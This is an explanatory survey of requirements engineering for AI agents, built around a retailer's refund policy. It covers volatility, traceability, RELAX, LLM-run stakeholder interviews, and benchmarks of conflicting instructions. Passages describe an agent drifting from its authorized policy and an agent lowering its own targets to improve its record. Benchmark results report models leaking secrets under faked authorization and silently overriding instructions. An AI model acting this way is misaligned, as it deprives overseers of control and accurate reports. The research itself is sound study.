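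The world may have changed since the goals were written down. A new law might entitle customers to cash, for example. PPI's *Software Requirements and the Ethics of Software Engineering* (2021) points out that the Y2K problem, in which programs stored years as two digits, began as a user requirement, not a coding error. Many engineers warned that it would cause trouble, but clients and managers ignored them.

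Stakeholders may have learned what they want by seeing the system work. Support might discover that customers care less about the credit than about knowing when the check will end, which was probably just as true in April, before anyone knew it.

The people who make the decisions, or the power they hold, may have changed. A new finance director may never have agreed to credits, or the chief executive may have moved responsibility for refunds from one department to another. Different people now have to agree, even if the facts about customers and fraud are the same.

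Finally, the system may have changed the work. If credits reduce complaints, support might move staff to other jobs, leaving nobody to explain to a customer why a credit was reversed. The computer scientist Meir Lehman called programs like this "E-type", for "embedded", because they become part of the world they model. Easterbrook (2004) explains in *Evolving Requirements*, a set of lecture slides, that such software and its surroundings keep changing each other.

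### How often do requirements change?

Requirements volatility is the rate at which requirements change. PPI gives measured rates from less than 1% to more than 4% a month, which would be roughly 12% to 48% over a year. *Requirements Change* (Davis, Nurmuliani and colleagues, 2008) cites two sources from the 1990s that give 20% and 53% as the share of original requirements that change before a project ends.

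*Scope Creep or Embrace Change* (2018) surveyed 70 software professionals about their last completed project with a budget above €100,000. In 43% of the projects, more than 30% of the requirements had been added, removed or changed. Respondents could give several reasons for the changes, and 78% mentioned learning during the project, 27% too little analysis at the start, and 16% outside events. The survey had no separate category for changes in power or for effects of the system on people's work, so it doesn't show how common those are.

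These figures count different things, so averaging them makes little sense. They also describe software projects, mostly during development. None of them measures how often a company changes its instructions to an AI agent already at work.

*A Study of the Impact of Requirements Volatility on Software Project Performance* (Zowghi and Nurmuliani, 2002) found that, among 52 Australian projects, those with more volatile requirements were less likely to finish on time (a correlation of −0.41) or on budget (−0.31). But its measure of volatility included how hard stakeholders found it to agree, so some of the effect may come from disagreement. Respondents answered from memory, and only 52 of the 430 companies contacted gave usable answers. Lateness may also cause volatility, because a late project has more time to accumulate changes.

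Late changes are usually more expensive because they undo finished work. Slides from the University of Southern California also list staff frustration and time spent waiting for approval among the effects. NASA sets stricter limits as a project advances, accepting 40% volatility at the critical design review but only 10% when the software is ready for testing.

Projects can also be organized to cope with change, as agile teams do by working in short cycles and expecting to revise their plans. In the 2018 survey, about eight of the 26 agile projects with many changes (31%) succeeded on every measure, compared with about four of the 26 with fewer changes (15%). Among agile projects with many changes, those that delivered working software more than four times a year did better. None of the non-agile projects with many changes fully succeeded, but there were only four.

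Davis and colleagues argue that documented requirements should change in proportion to people's actual needs. They object to treating volatility itself as the problem, because a project can eliminate it by refusing every change. If fraud doubles in June and the retailer keeps its April rules, its requirements are stable but serve it badly. The argument is sensible, but they offer no measurements of needs to support it.

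### Tracing and controlling changes

Traceability means being able to follow a requirement back to its source and forward to whatever depends on it. In the refund case, the $200 threshold should link back to the finance director who set it and the reason for it, and forward to the agent's payment rules and the messages customers receive. If finance raises the threshold to $300, these links show what else needs editing and whether the original reason still applies.

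The record of a requirement should name more than its author. Easterbrook describes a scheme by Gotel and Finkelstein that separates the person who wanted a requirement, the person who decided its content and the person who wrote it down. If the agent drafts the April policy from a meeting, it has only written the policy down, so questions about the policy should go to somebody else. The record should also show who is responsible now, who needs to hear about proposed changes, and what knowledge the company would lose if a particular person left.

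Keeping such records takes a lot of work, and the people who create the links often aren't the ones who benefit. *Status Quo in Requirements Engineering* (2018), a survey of practitioners, found that links from requirements to code or design documents were common, but that teams rarely changed the specifications. An agent that follows a link to a specification may therefore rely on an outdated one, as Team Agent relied on old files. A language model could make the links easier to create, but it couldn't recover a reason that nobody recorded.

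Zowghi and Nurmuliani found that traceability had no significant effect on volatility. This is a weak argument against traceability, since its purpose is to show what a change affects, not to prevent the change.

Change control determines which changes take effect. The team agrees on a stable version of the requirements, called a baseline. Anyone who wants to alter it submits a change request, and a review board considers the requests together because two harmless changes can be harmful in combination. Suppose the support team asks to let customers spend provisional credits on gift cards, and the online store asks to deliver gift cards by email. If the retailer accepts both, someone could turn a false claim into a gift card within minutes, since the rule about waiting to ship goods doesn't cover email.

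Prototypes help people discover what they want before a change becomes expensive. The agent could apply a proposed rule to last month's refunds and show each department what would have happened. The retailer could then try the rule on a small share of customers and revise it every few weeks. Zowghi and Nurmuliani's respondents reported that requirements fluctuated after users saw early prototypes, and the researchers consider change at this stage constructive.

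### Requirements that can bend

A review board that meets once a month may not notice a problem for weeks, so an alternative is to monitor requirements while the system runs. Lapouchnian (2011), in *Exploiting Requirements Variability for Software Customization and Adaptation*, proposes "awareness requirements", or requirements about whether other requirements and domain assumptions hold. For example, the retailer could require that 95% of each week's credits go out within a day, and that the agent report any week in which fraud checks take longer than three days. A feedback loop then monitors the results, looks for the cause of any failure and tries to compensate for it.

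Some requirements should also be allowed to give way temporarily. Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, in *RELAX*, present a language for stating which ones may do so and under what uncertainty. For each requirement, engineers follow these steps:

1. They ask whether it must always hold. If so, it is an invariant and stays as it is. Legal's recorded reason for each refusal would be one.
2. They identify the conditions that could make it hard to meet, and what the system can observe about them.
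3. If there is enough uncertainty to matter, they add a phrase such as AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE or AS MANY AS POSSIBLE. Otherwise, they treat it as an invariant too.

The retailer's requirement for provisional credits might look like this:

- **Requirement:** The company SHALL give a provisional credit for each refund above $200 AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE AFTER the parcel arrives, and BEFORE the end of the third day.
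- **ENV** (the relevant conditions): when each parcel arrived, and how many are waiting for inspection.
- **MON** (what the agent can observe): the carrier's delivery scans, and the acceptance dates in the warehouse system.
- **REL** (how the observations reveal the conditions): a scan shows when a parcel arrived, and a parcel with a scan but no acceptance date is still waiting.
- **DEP** (effects on other requirements): a later credit makes it harder to keep customers' trust, but gives staff more time to open each box before accepting the goods.

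Filling in MON can expose a gap in what the system observes. Without the carrier's scans, for example, the agent would miss the parcels that wait until Friday.

The three-day limit is also important because RELAX uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. A credit on arrival fully satisfies AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE, and a later one satisfies it less. But the degree never reaches zero, so without the limit, a credit after a month would still partly satisfy the requirement.

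Unlike a list of exceptions, this approach doesn't require anyone to foresee every problem or solution. If the warehouse falls behind, the agent could ask for extra staff or have workers open the most valuable parcels first. But this approach also gives the agent more discretion, so the invariants have to rule out unacceptable shortcuts.

Whittle and colleagues tried the language on a written description of a smart home for Mary, a 65-year-old woman with high blood pressure. They allowed the system to fall short temporarily on ensuring that she drinks enough, as long as it meets the requirement EVENTUALLY. This operator sets no deadline, although they describe the feature as life-critical. They also stood in for the stakeholders in deciding which requirements could be relaxed. Support and finance would probably argue about that decision, because relaxing a requirement for one department may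 burden the other.

### Why a settled conflict can return

An agreement depends on facts that somebody may later change for an unrelated reason. Easterbrook and Nuseibeh show this in *Managing Inconsistencies in an Evolving Specification* with another version of Anne and Bob's telephone diagrams. Anne and Bob put off resolving their disagreement about whether hanging up ends a received call. Bob then edits his diagram to fix a different inconsistency, and the edit accidentally makes it agree with Anne's on hanging up too. Later, while adding call forwarding, he notices the mistake and corrects it, so the original disagreement returns.

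The proposed software would warn Bob at this point. Its work record shows that the move he is deleting had repaired an earlier inconsistency, so it suggests checking the consistency rule involved again. He can ignore the warning. The software hadn't told him about the accidental repair when it happened, because there could be too many such side effects to report. It also tracks only the inconsistencies that somebody has already detected, so the diagrams may disagree even when its list is empty.

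The agreement on provisional credits could break down in a similar way. Suppose support accepted it in April because fraud checks took no more than three days, so customers wouldn't wait long for anything they bought with the credit. In September, finance hires an outside firm whose checks are more accurate but take ten days. Finance considers this an internal matter. Customers still get their credit on the first day, and no credit becomes final before its check ends, so nobody has broken a rule. But a customer who returns a coat and uses the credit to buy another now waits ten days for it to ship, and support objects to that delay just as it objected to slow refunds.

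An agent that had saved only the final policy would see nothing wrong. It would need records like these to notice the problem:

| Record from April | What it contains | What the agent could notice in September |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on consent | Support accepts credits while checks take no more than three days | Checks now take ten days |
| Conflict that the agreement settled | Support's one-day deadline against finance's fraud check | A change to the check may revive this conflict |
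| Assumption and its source | Finance's figures on how long checks take | The figures describe the old checks |
| People to notify | The head of support and the finance director | Finance made the change, and support may not know |

The agent would also need to learn about the new firm, or at least monitor how long checks take. It could then tell both departments that a condition of their agreement no longer holds. The change alone wouldn't justify cancelling the credits, because support might still prefer them to a ten-day wait for any refund. The departments could also agree to ship low-cost goods before the check ends, or use the slower checks only for suspicious claims.

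### Authorized changes, drift and attempts to reopen a decision

Suppose that in October the agent stops giving credits above $500. If the person with authority over refunds set this limit after hearing from both departments, the change is authorized, and the agent should follow it even if it conflicts with months of earlier instructions.

The agent may instead have started avoiding large credits because it often had to reverse them. Nobody asked it to, so this is drift, even if it saves money. Or the finance director, without telling support, may have messaged the agent to "hold off on the big ones." That would be one stakeholder's attempt to reopen a decision. The payment logs could look identical in all three cases.

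To distinguish them, the agent or an auditor should check whether somebody with authority over the matter made a decision before the behavior changed. The finance director might be allowed to stop a suspicious payment but not to end credits above $500 for everyone. In that case, the agent should keep the April policy in force but pass the request to whoever can change the policy, because finance may have discovered a new kind of fraud. The April records would also help show whether finance has new evidence or is repeating an objection that the departments have already considered.

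Drift is easier to miss when it is gradual. If the agent gives credits one hour later each week, every week looks much like the one before, but after 24 weeks customers are waiting a day longer. An auditor should compare the agent's behavior with the last authorized baseline as well as with the previous week. A delay that RELAX permits isn't drift, because somebody approved it in advance. But the agent should return to normal once the warehouse has caught up.

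An agent can also mistake a temporary exception for a new goal. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) imagine a manager who tells an employee to withhold information from a client during negotiations. The employee values transparency but may accept this briefly without giving up that value. Tzeng and Dignum argue that AI systems should reason about values over long periods and adapt as those values change. An agent that learned from this one instruction might keep withholding information after the negotiations ended, so agents should record who granted an exception and when it expires.

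In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) offer a method for deciding what to change after a system fails. They start from the Zave–Jackson formula and consider three repairs: changing the system, revising the requirement, or stating more precisely the conditions in which the system should work. They tested the method on a simulated car that sometimes failed to brake for pedestrians, especially children and in bad weather. For example, engineers could improve the car's detection of pedestrians or rule out driving in extreme fog.

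All three repairs can be reasonable, but an agent that could choose among them on its own might improve its record by lowering its target. If 20% of credits are late, it could work faster, promise credits within two days, or declare that the promise doesn't apply in December. It can suggest the last two, but adopting either changes what the retailer promises its customers, so whoever has authority over that promise should decide.

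Neither of these papers tests whether an AI agent follows an organization's instructions correctly as they change. Tzeng and Dignum present a position, and Bennaceur and colleagues study a braking system. The Google study came closer, but its researchers didn't change the agent's instructions. Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent the April agreement and later asking it to stop giving credits above $500. In some trials the request would be an authorized amendment, in others a message from one department or a one-week exception. They could then measure how often the agent responds correctly to each kind of request, and whether it returns to the April policy when the exception ends.

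## How well do language models interview stakeholders?

The April agreement on credits depended on a condition that support had stated, and someone had to ask support for it. The retailer's agent could ask such questions itself by interviewing people one at a time in a chat window.

### How an automated interview works

Suppose the agent interviews a warehouse supervisor about returned goods. A typical system works in four steps:

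1. **Opening brief.** The developers give the model a role and a purpose, and the supervisor describes the work in a few sentences.
2. **Follow-up questions.** After each answer, the model either asks about something unclear, such as what "accepted" means, or raises a new subject.
3. **Running list.** The software lists the details it needs, and marks each one as confirmed, rejected or not yet explored.
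4. **Summary.** The model writes down what it has understood, and the supervisor corrects it.

Models are fairly good at asking follow-up questions. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) compared questions from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with questions people wrote. GPT-4o's were generally no better or worse.

It is harder to know when to stop following up and change the subject. Singhal and colleagues built a tool for human interviewers that tracks which topics have come up and suggests questions on request. They compared 21 untrained interviewers who used it with 22 who had an hour of training and no tool. Those with the tool asked more follow-up questions per topic (3.4 versus 1.2) but covered fewer topics (9.6 versus 14.5). Because the groups also differed in training, we can't tell how much of this difference is due to the tool. In the warehouse, more follow-up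 questions might reveal why some parcels wait until Friday, but only if the interview gets to those parcels.

### How much does an interview uncover?

In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) had GPT-4o run whole interviews by itself. In 33 sessions, participants, mostly computer science students, read a description of a hair salon or a ski resort company and played someone who wanted software for it. The researchers checked the summary of each interview against their list of requirements, 8 for the salon and 12 for the ski company. With a three-sentence prompt, the chatbot elicited 60.9% of the requirements in full and another 12.8% in part. A much longer prompt with interviewing guidelines did no better.

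Participants also rated one another's transcripts for common interviewing mistakes, such as asking very long questions. The ratings were similar to those of 18 earlier interviews by students who had practiced spotting these mistakes. This suggests the chatbot did about as well as trained beginners, but doesn't show how it compares with a professional. Nobody counted how many requirements a human interviewer would have found, so the 73.7% has no human baseline. The participants had just read the answers, whereas a real salon owner would have to think of them.

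The questionnaire didn't cover some of the chatbot's mistakes. It gave one participant a baseless price estimate for the project and asked another for an email address. When people seemed short of time, it ended the interview quickly, sometimes without giving them a summary to correct.

*ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test in which one language model interviews another, which plays a client who wants a website. The client gives a short description and has a fixed list of further details, about six on average, which it reveals only when the interviewer asks about them. Over 101 websites, the best of the seven models tested as interviewers found 32% of these details and the worst found 8%. GPT-5.2 found 13%, although it used almost all of its 20 turns. The interviewers hardly ever asked what the site should look like. Most of the models tested date from late 2025,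 so current ones may do better.

A follow-up study tested whether these results would improve if the model had an experienced interviewer's sense of what to ask. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *From Chat to Interview*, call this an "experience ontology". It is a tree of topics with three levels. At the top are interaction, content and style. Below these are features such as search, and below each feature are details to settle, such as how to sort the results. Experts chose the top level, and a model filled in the rest from descriptions of other websites. The researchers added the parts of their system to GPT-5.1 one at a time:

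| Version | Unstated details found |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone | 13% |
| With the tree of topics | 41% |
| And ranking topics by the opening brief | 58% |
| And ranking them again after each answer | 64% |
| And dropping topics the stakeholder rejects | 69% |

The best rival method, which guides the model with a list of common interviewer mistakes, found 52%. Six other models found 55% to 68% with the full system, so the system's structure seems to matter more than the choice of model.

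The test suits this method unusually well because it sorts the hidden details into the same three groups as the top of the tree. The largest gain was in style, from 17% with the best competing method to 55%, and a tree that lists style as a topic prompts the model to ask about it. The advantage may be smaller in a warehouse, where nobody knows in advance which topics matter. In a small trial, six students played the salon and ski roles and rated the system's effectiveness 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for the best competing method.

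A tree built from other companies' returns processes might well include the question "How long after a parcel arrives do staff enter it?", which would uncover the Friday routine. But dropping rejected topics is risky when people's accounts differ from what they do. If the agent asks whether staff ever enter returns late, a supervisor who considers Friday on time will say no. The software would then mark the topic as rejected and skip the questions that could correct the mistake.

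### Which missing facts matter?

Finding more facts isn't always useful, since many of them wouldn't change what the agent does. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this problem, with 43 planning tasks such as routing deliveries or assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and some records, and an operator knows facts that are in neither. The operator answers only questions about specific things, so the agent learns nothing by asking "Any other constraints?"

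The five kinds of hidden facts are unwritten standing rules, sudden accidents, new information, system updates that haven't reached the records, and errors in the records. In one task, a worker's certificate for nursing checks has lapsed but the records still list it.

For each fact, the researchers calculate how much the agent could lose by not knowing it:

regret = min over plans *x* of max(loss of *x* if the records are right, loss of *x* if the hidden fact is true)

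The loss is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. The formula picks the plan whose worse outcome is least bad. If one plan is best either way, the regret is 0 and asking can't improve the decision. In a task about shared rides, one vehicle's 10:00 return deadline changes the best routes, while the other vehicle's 10:40 deadline sounds just as important but doesn't affect them.

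When four models had all the facts at the start, between 5% and 28% of their first plans were unworkable. When they had to ask for the facts, the share rose to between 58% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 98% for GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked less than one question per task. The other three models learned 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the plan, and 32% to 41% of the similar-sounding facts that wouldn't. On 17 larger tasks, this small difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task, and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of those that didn't.

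The models' main weakness is therefore that they can't tell which facts would change the decision. Tang and colleagues don't report misses for each of the five kinds, so it isn't clear whether models overlook unwritten rules more often than, say, outdated records.

In the refund case, whether support and finance conflict at all depends on whether fraud checks take one day or three, not on which firm does them. Before an interview, an agent could work out its policy under each possible answer to a question, and then start with the questions whose answers would change that policy.

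### What the model adds

An interviewer can also give people ideas they didn't have before. About 15% of the questions from LLMREI's short prompt introduced something new, such as a loyalty program for the salon. When one participant wasn't sure how customers would make a booking, the chatbot wrote out the steps itself. A real owner might accept such a suggestion out of politeness, and the requirements would then list the chatbot's idea as the owner's wish.

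*LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues, 2026) describes LENS, a system in which a model adds ideas by design. Employees of eSentire, a cybersecurity company, ran twelve interviews with colleagues about their work. Each lasted about an hour and had three participants on average. LENS then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to read the transcripts.

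It first listed the requirements that participants had stated. The researchers scored the list with F1, the combination of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model listed 22 requirements. About 16 were right (a precision of 73%) and it missed none (a recall of 100%), so F1 was 84.4%. That score is based on a small number of requirements and is the best result from four settings of the model's randomness. The other three scored between 56.5% and 78%. The most common error was to treat a description of manual work as a request to automate it.

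LENS then used the transcripts and a list of the company's software to infer requirements that nobody had stated. Two experts at eSentire rated 104 of these and on average thought 75% would save time, though nobody built any of them to check. The experts agreed only moderately. One expected large savings from 27% of the requirements and the other from 57%.

A requirement can also save time without meeting a need. One of the inferred requirements was to transcribe and screen recordings of analysts' calls, to save time for whoever assesses the analysts. The analysts might object to software judging every call, but the experts rated only time saved, novelty and feasibility. Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that a better definition would consider whether stakeholders find a requirement acceptable. In the warehouse, a model that read about the Friday routine might propose accepting every parcel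 automatically on arrival. That would be a mistake if staff are waiting for the supervisor who inspects damaged goods.

Even a model that only rewords what people say can change its meaning. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026) asked 26 users of programming tools to write five requirements each for a new tool. GPT-4o rewrote all 130, and the participants compared each rewrite with their original. They generally preferred the rewrites for readability, reasoning, lack of ambiguity and fit with what they had meant. In 43% of cases, they said the rewrite added something important that they had left out.

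The participants reported factual or logical errors in only seven of the rewritten statements. The ten experienced users found six of these among their 50 statements, while the 16 less experienced users found one among their 80. It seems more likely that the less experienced users missed errors than that GPT-4o made fewer for them. Participants also made nine comments about lost meaning or focus. They knew that an AI was involved and judged the statements right away, so the study can't show whether they would still have agreed with the new wording once somebody had built the tool.

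Suppose the head of support says, "Refunds should go out within a day." The agent offers a more polished version: "As head of support, I want all approved refunds to go out within a day so that customers trust us." A busy person might well accept it. But "approved" could exclude every refund still waiting for a fraud check, which would give finance what it wants. The agent should point out that it added the word and ask whether the head of support meant it.

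### Who was on the other side?

Most of these studies didn't involve real stakeholders, and in those that did, a model didn't run the interview:

| Study | Who asked | Who answered | Real stakeholders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korn and colleagues | A model | Mostly students playing a role | No |
| Jin and colleagues, *ReqElicitGym* | A model | A model | No |
| Jin and colleagues, *From Chat to Interview* | A model | A model, and six students playing roles | No |
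| Tang and colleagues | A model | A model, and 19 people holding notes | No |
| Singhal and colleagues | People, some with a model's help | Students who regularly used the apps | Yes, in a role-play exercise |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | People | Employees describing their own work | Yes |
| Mircea and colleagues | Nobody; participants wrote statements | Users of programming tools | Yes |

Giving a simulated interviewee a fixed list of needs lets researchers count how many the interviewer finds. But real people may work out what they want during the interview, or change their minds. The simulated customer in *ReqElicitGym* also replies that it doesn't care about anything missing from its list, so an interviewer gets no credit for asking a useful question that the researchers hadn't thought of.

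Jin and colleagues checked their simulated customer against 33 interviews with what they call real users, and found substantial agreement about when to reveal a requirement. But these users were probably students playing a role, because 15 of the interviews were about a salon and 18 about a ski company, exactly as in LLMREI. The researchers also told the simulated customer whether each question was relevant, which made agreement easier.

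Tang and colleagues found that when the agent proposed a wrong plan, human operators left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, often saying only that the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated operator left it out in 7%. The researchers then adjusted the simulation to behave more like people, which raised its rate to 48%. The people in the study had the facts in front of them and nothing to lose by sharing them, so a warehouse worker who worries about being blamed for late refunds would probably hold back more.

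None of the studies tested what a model does when stakeholders disagree. The participants in the eSentire interviews ranged from analysts to directors, so some may have disagreed, but the researchers don't report on this. Their instructions to the model included a standard list of qualities for well-written requirements, including that they shouldn't conflict. If an analyst and a director had wanted opposite things, a model following that instruction might have left out one of their requirements.

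### Interviewing everyone

The best argument for automated interviews is that they can include people whom nobody would otherwise have time to interview. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on an AI interviewer's conversations with people in 159 countries and 70 languages. In an earlier test, Anthropic had its interviewer talk to 1,250 professionals and passed the results to human researchers. In both projects, real people talked about their own lives, but they didn't have to agree on a single policy.

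Korn and colleagues also expect the greatest benefit when there are many stakeholders. They suggest having a chatbot do the first round of interviews so that human analysts can concentrate on the difficult or sensitive ones. The retailer could interview every warehouse worker on every shift, and would learn about the Friday routine if even one of them mentioned it. It could also invite customers who have stopped shopping there, though those who reply may differ from those who don't.

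More interviews don't settle a conflict and may hide it. Suppose the head of support confirms a summary that promises refunds within a day, and the finance director confirms one that requires a fraud check. Both summaries are accurate, but neither person knows about the other's. If the agent counts how often people mention each wish, a support team of 60 will outweigh a finance team of four, no matter how much authority each has over refunds.

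The agent therefore needs a second round of interviews in which it asks both departments about the same case, such as a $250 refund whose check takes three days. It has to do this without revealing its sources. If one worker on a small shift mentions the Friday parcels and the agent asks the supervisor about them the next morning, the supervisor may easily guess who mentioned them.

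## What do AI agents do when the people they serve disagree?

Once the retailer's agent has asked support and finance about the same $250 refund, it has two instructions and can't follow both. Several research groups have tested what language models do with conflicting instructions. Most of their tests include a statement of whose instruction should win, which the retailer's agent doesn't have.

### Obeying the higher rank

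The broadest of these tests is Muses-Bench, which Yang and colleagues built from simulated workplaces. They put 26 models through three tasks.

The first task is handling conflicting instructions. In 304 scenarios with 2 to 10 people, the model lists the requests it will accept and those it will refuse. The list's F1 score falls when the model wrongly accepts or wrongly refuses a request. In other scenarios, the model writes the responses, and a program checks simple conditions, such as whether a report stays under 100 words. Execution accuracy is the share of conditions met.

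In the second task, the model guards a secret and has a list of the people who may see it. People not on the list have up to ten rounds to try to get the secret, for example by faking authorization or claiming an emergency. The privacy score is the share of unauthorized people the model keeps the secret from, and the utility score is the share of authorized people who get what they asked for.

The third task is to schedule a meeting. The model succeeds if it finds a time that suits everyone who has to attend. In half of the 216 scenarios, people state their availability at the start, and in the other half they hold some of it back until asked.

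These four models had the highest averages, with all scores out of 100:

| Model | Choosing requests (F1) | Execution accuracy | Privacy | Utility | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

GPT-5.6-Sol almost never revealed a secret, but it also failed to help about two in five of the people who were entitled to the information. Claude Sonnet 5 helped more of them, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. It revealed secrets to fewer than one in 300 unauthorized people at first and about one in 11 by the end. A company that tested it with a single question would have missed this decline.

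GPT-5.6-Sol's execution accuracy was 94.2% when people's requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. Yang and colleagues present such drops as a failure to handle conflict, but the top-ranked requests in the conflict scenarios also seem to have been harder to carry out in the first place. The researchers gave four older models those requests one at a time, without the conflicting ones. GPT-5.2 scored 77.7%, almost the same as the 77.3% it scored with the conflicting requests present, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse without them. Two weaker models improved by 6 and 11 points, so conflict probably did confuse them. Nobody ran this check on GPT-5.6-Sol, so it isn't clear how much of its drop comes from the disagreement.

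The evidence from scheduling is stronger. The researchers reran the meetings for the same four older models, with the same constraints but a single organizer who answered from everybody's calendars. Success rose by 15 to 32 points, so most of the difficulty was in keeping track of several people. In one case Llama-3-70B, an older model, announced a consensus on Wednesday at 10:30 although a required participant had just said that he had system maintenance then. The absolute scores depend on which model plays the participants, and success fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played them.

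### The ranking comes with the test

In all three tasks, the prompt specifies who decides. It contains an instruction to follow the person with the higher authority, a list of who may see the secret, or the names of the people who have to attend. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they test compliance with explicit policies. A model could score 100 on all three tasks and still be unable to find out whether support or finance decides when to pay a $250 refund.

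They also warn against treating their ranking as a recommendation. They argue that in a real company, authority should come from records of who owns a task, who has delegated it and who has consented, and that people should be able to contest the assistant's decision.

One of their experiments separated authority from seniority. They showed job titles beside the authority levels and gave the top level to the most junior title, which was a junior employee or an intern in 294 of 368 scenarios. The prompt explained that authority depended on who owned the task. Three of the four models tested did as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points. A model like that might give too much weight to the finance director's view of when the warehouse should accept a parcel, even after reading that the warehouse supervisor decides.

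More detailed rules don't reliably help. Adding a verified register of names, roles and ranks, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts, raised Qwen3-30B's score by about 7 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 6.

### Twelve levels of priority

A large company may have many more levels of authority than models usually learn to distinguish. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on up to 12 levels in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*. Their ManyIH-Bench has 853 tasks in which each competing instruction has a numbered tag, and the instruction with the lower number takes priority. In a coding task, for example, one instruction might call for tabs and another for two spaces. The model has to write working code that follows the higher-priority instruction on every point of style.

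Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 42.7% of tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 33.2%. These models date from early 2026, and current ones may well do better.

The scores understate how often models follow each instruction, because a single mistake fails the whole task. Tasks in the non-coding half of the benchmark have an average of 12.8 instructions that the model must satisfy. A model that got each one right 93% of the time, independently, would pass only about 40% of those tasks, since 0.93^12.8 ≈ 0.4. But having to resolve priorities also lowers accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues kept the number of winning instructions in the coding tasks fixed and went from 6 priority levels with no conflicts to 12 levels with up to 11 conflicts, accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points.

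Models also reacted to details that shouldn't matter. In a version where the higher number wins, the researchers changed each number by up to three without changing the order. For five of the six models tested, at least 8% of results switched between pass and fail. Some of these switches may be chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5.4's pass rate on the coding tasks from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at the high setting.

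### Where an instruction arrives

An agent may also favor an instruction because of where it appears. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) introduces WhoWins, a benchmark of 1,080 scenarios that measures this. In one scenario, five instructions give incompatible ways to capitalize the names in a file. Across the benchmark, instructions come from five places: the company's standing policy, a configuration file, the user, a tool's output and a note saved from an earlier session. The researchers kept the wording of the instructions fixed and changed their order, the messages they arrived in and their labels.

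They collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 models that anyone can download: Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, in several sizes. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models went with the first one 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned before answering. When the lines were in separate messages, the models did so only 23% to 63% of the time.

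This could matter to the retailer if its departments' requests reach the agent in one message. If the software lists departments alphabetically, finance comes before support on every refund. WhoWins didn't test colleagues with equal standing, so this is an extrapolation. The retailer could check by swapping the order and seeing whether the agent's answer changes.

Models were no more reliable at following standing policy, which goes in the system message. Whoever deploys the model writes that message, and it is supposed to outrank the user. When a later line contradicted the policy, Qwen 3 followed the policy at most 17% of the time and Qwen 3.5 at most 42%. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank the developer's messages above the user's, followed it 63% and 76% of the time. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the policy less often when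 it was in the system message than when the same words were in a labeled user message. This may be because the system message also holds the tool descriptions, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the system message itself.

Stating the priorities helped models that reasoned first. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B followed them in 76% of its clear choices without reasoning and 95% with it. But models hardly ever mentioned the conflict. In simple two-way conflicts, at most 3% of the replies that picked a side flagged it or hedged. WhoWins looked for set phrases, so it may have missed some. Even so, a finance director whose instruction was overridden would usually not learn of it from the reply.

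### When nobody has said who wins

*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) comes closest to the retailer's situation because neither of its conflicting sources outranks the other. One is a saved note about what a user wants, and the other is a "skill" file that sets out the company's procedure. Pandey recorded which one the model followed. In one scenario, the note forbids changing an external database without the user's approval, while the skill says to update it at once if its structure doesn't match.

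Across 1,383 runs, three downloadable models did not consistently follow one source over the other. Which source they followed depended on the model, the kind of conflict and the order of the two texts. In conflicts over facts or procedures, placing the skill closer to the task always made the models follow it more often. In 89% of the runs, the model did not mention the contradiction. Much of the reason is that the models almost never wrote any text when they acted by calling a tool.

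If the retailer's agent behaved like this, it would pay some $250 refunds on the first day and hold others until the check ended. Each department would see its own rule followed some of the time, and neither would know that the other had a different rule, so the problem would be harder to find than a consistent mistake.

### One agent for each department

The retailer might try to avoid the problem by giving support, finance and legal an agent each. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that serves everybody with a team in which each agent serves one person. It used five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, and 77 scenarios in four settings. The single agent did better in all four settings.

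In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers want to run more jobs overnight than their shared computing budget allows. Each researcher tells an agent about deadlines and what will happen if a job isn't done. The score is the value of the finished work as a percentage of the highest value possible. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent scored 64%, a team whose agents could message one another scored 30%, and a team whose agents couldn't scored 7%.

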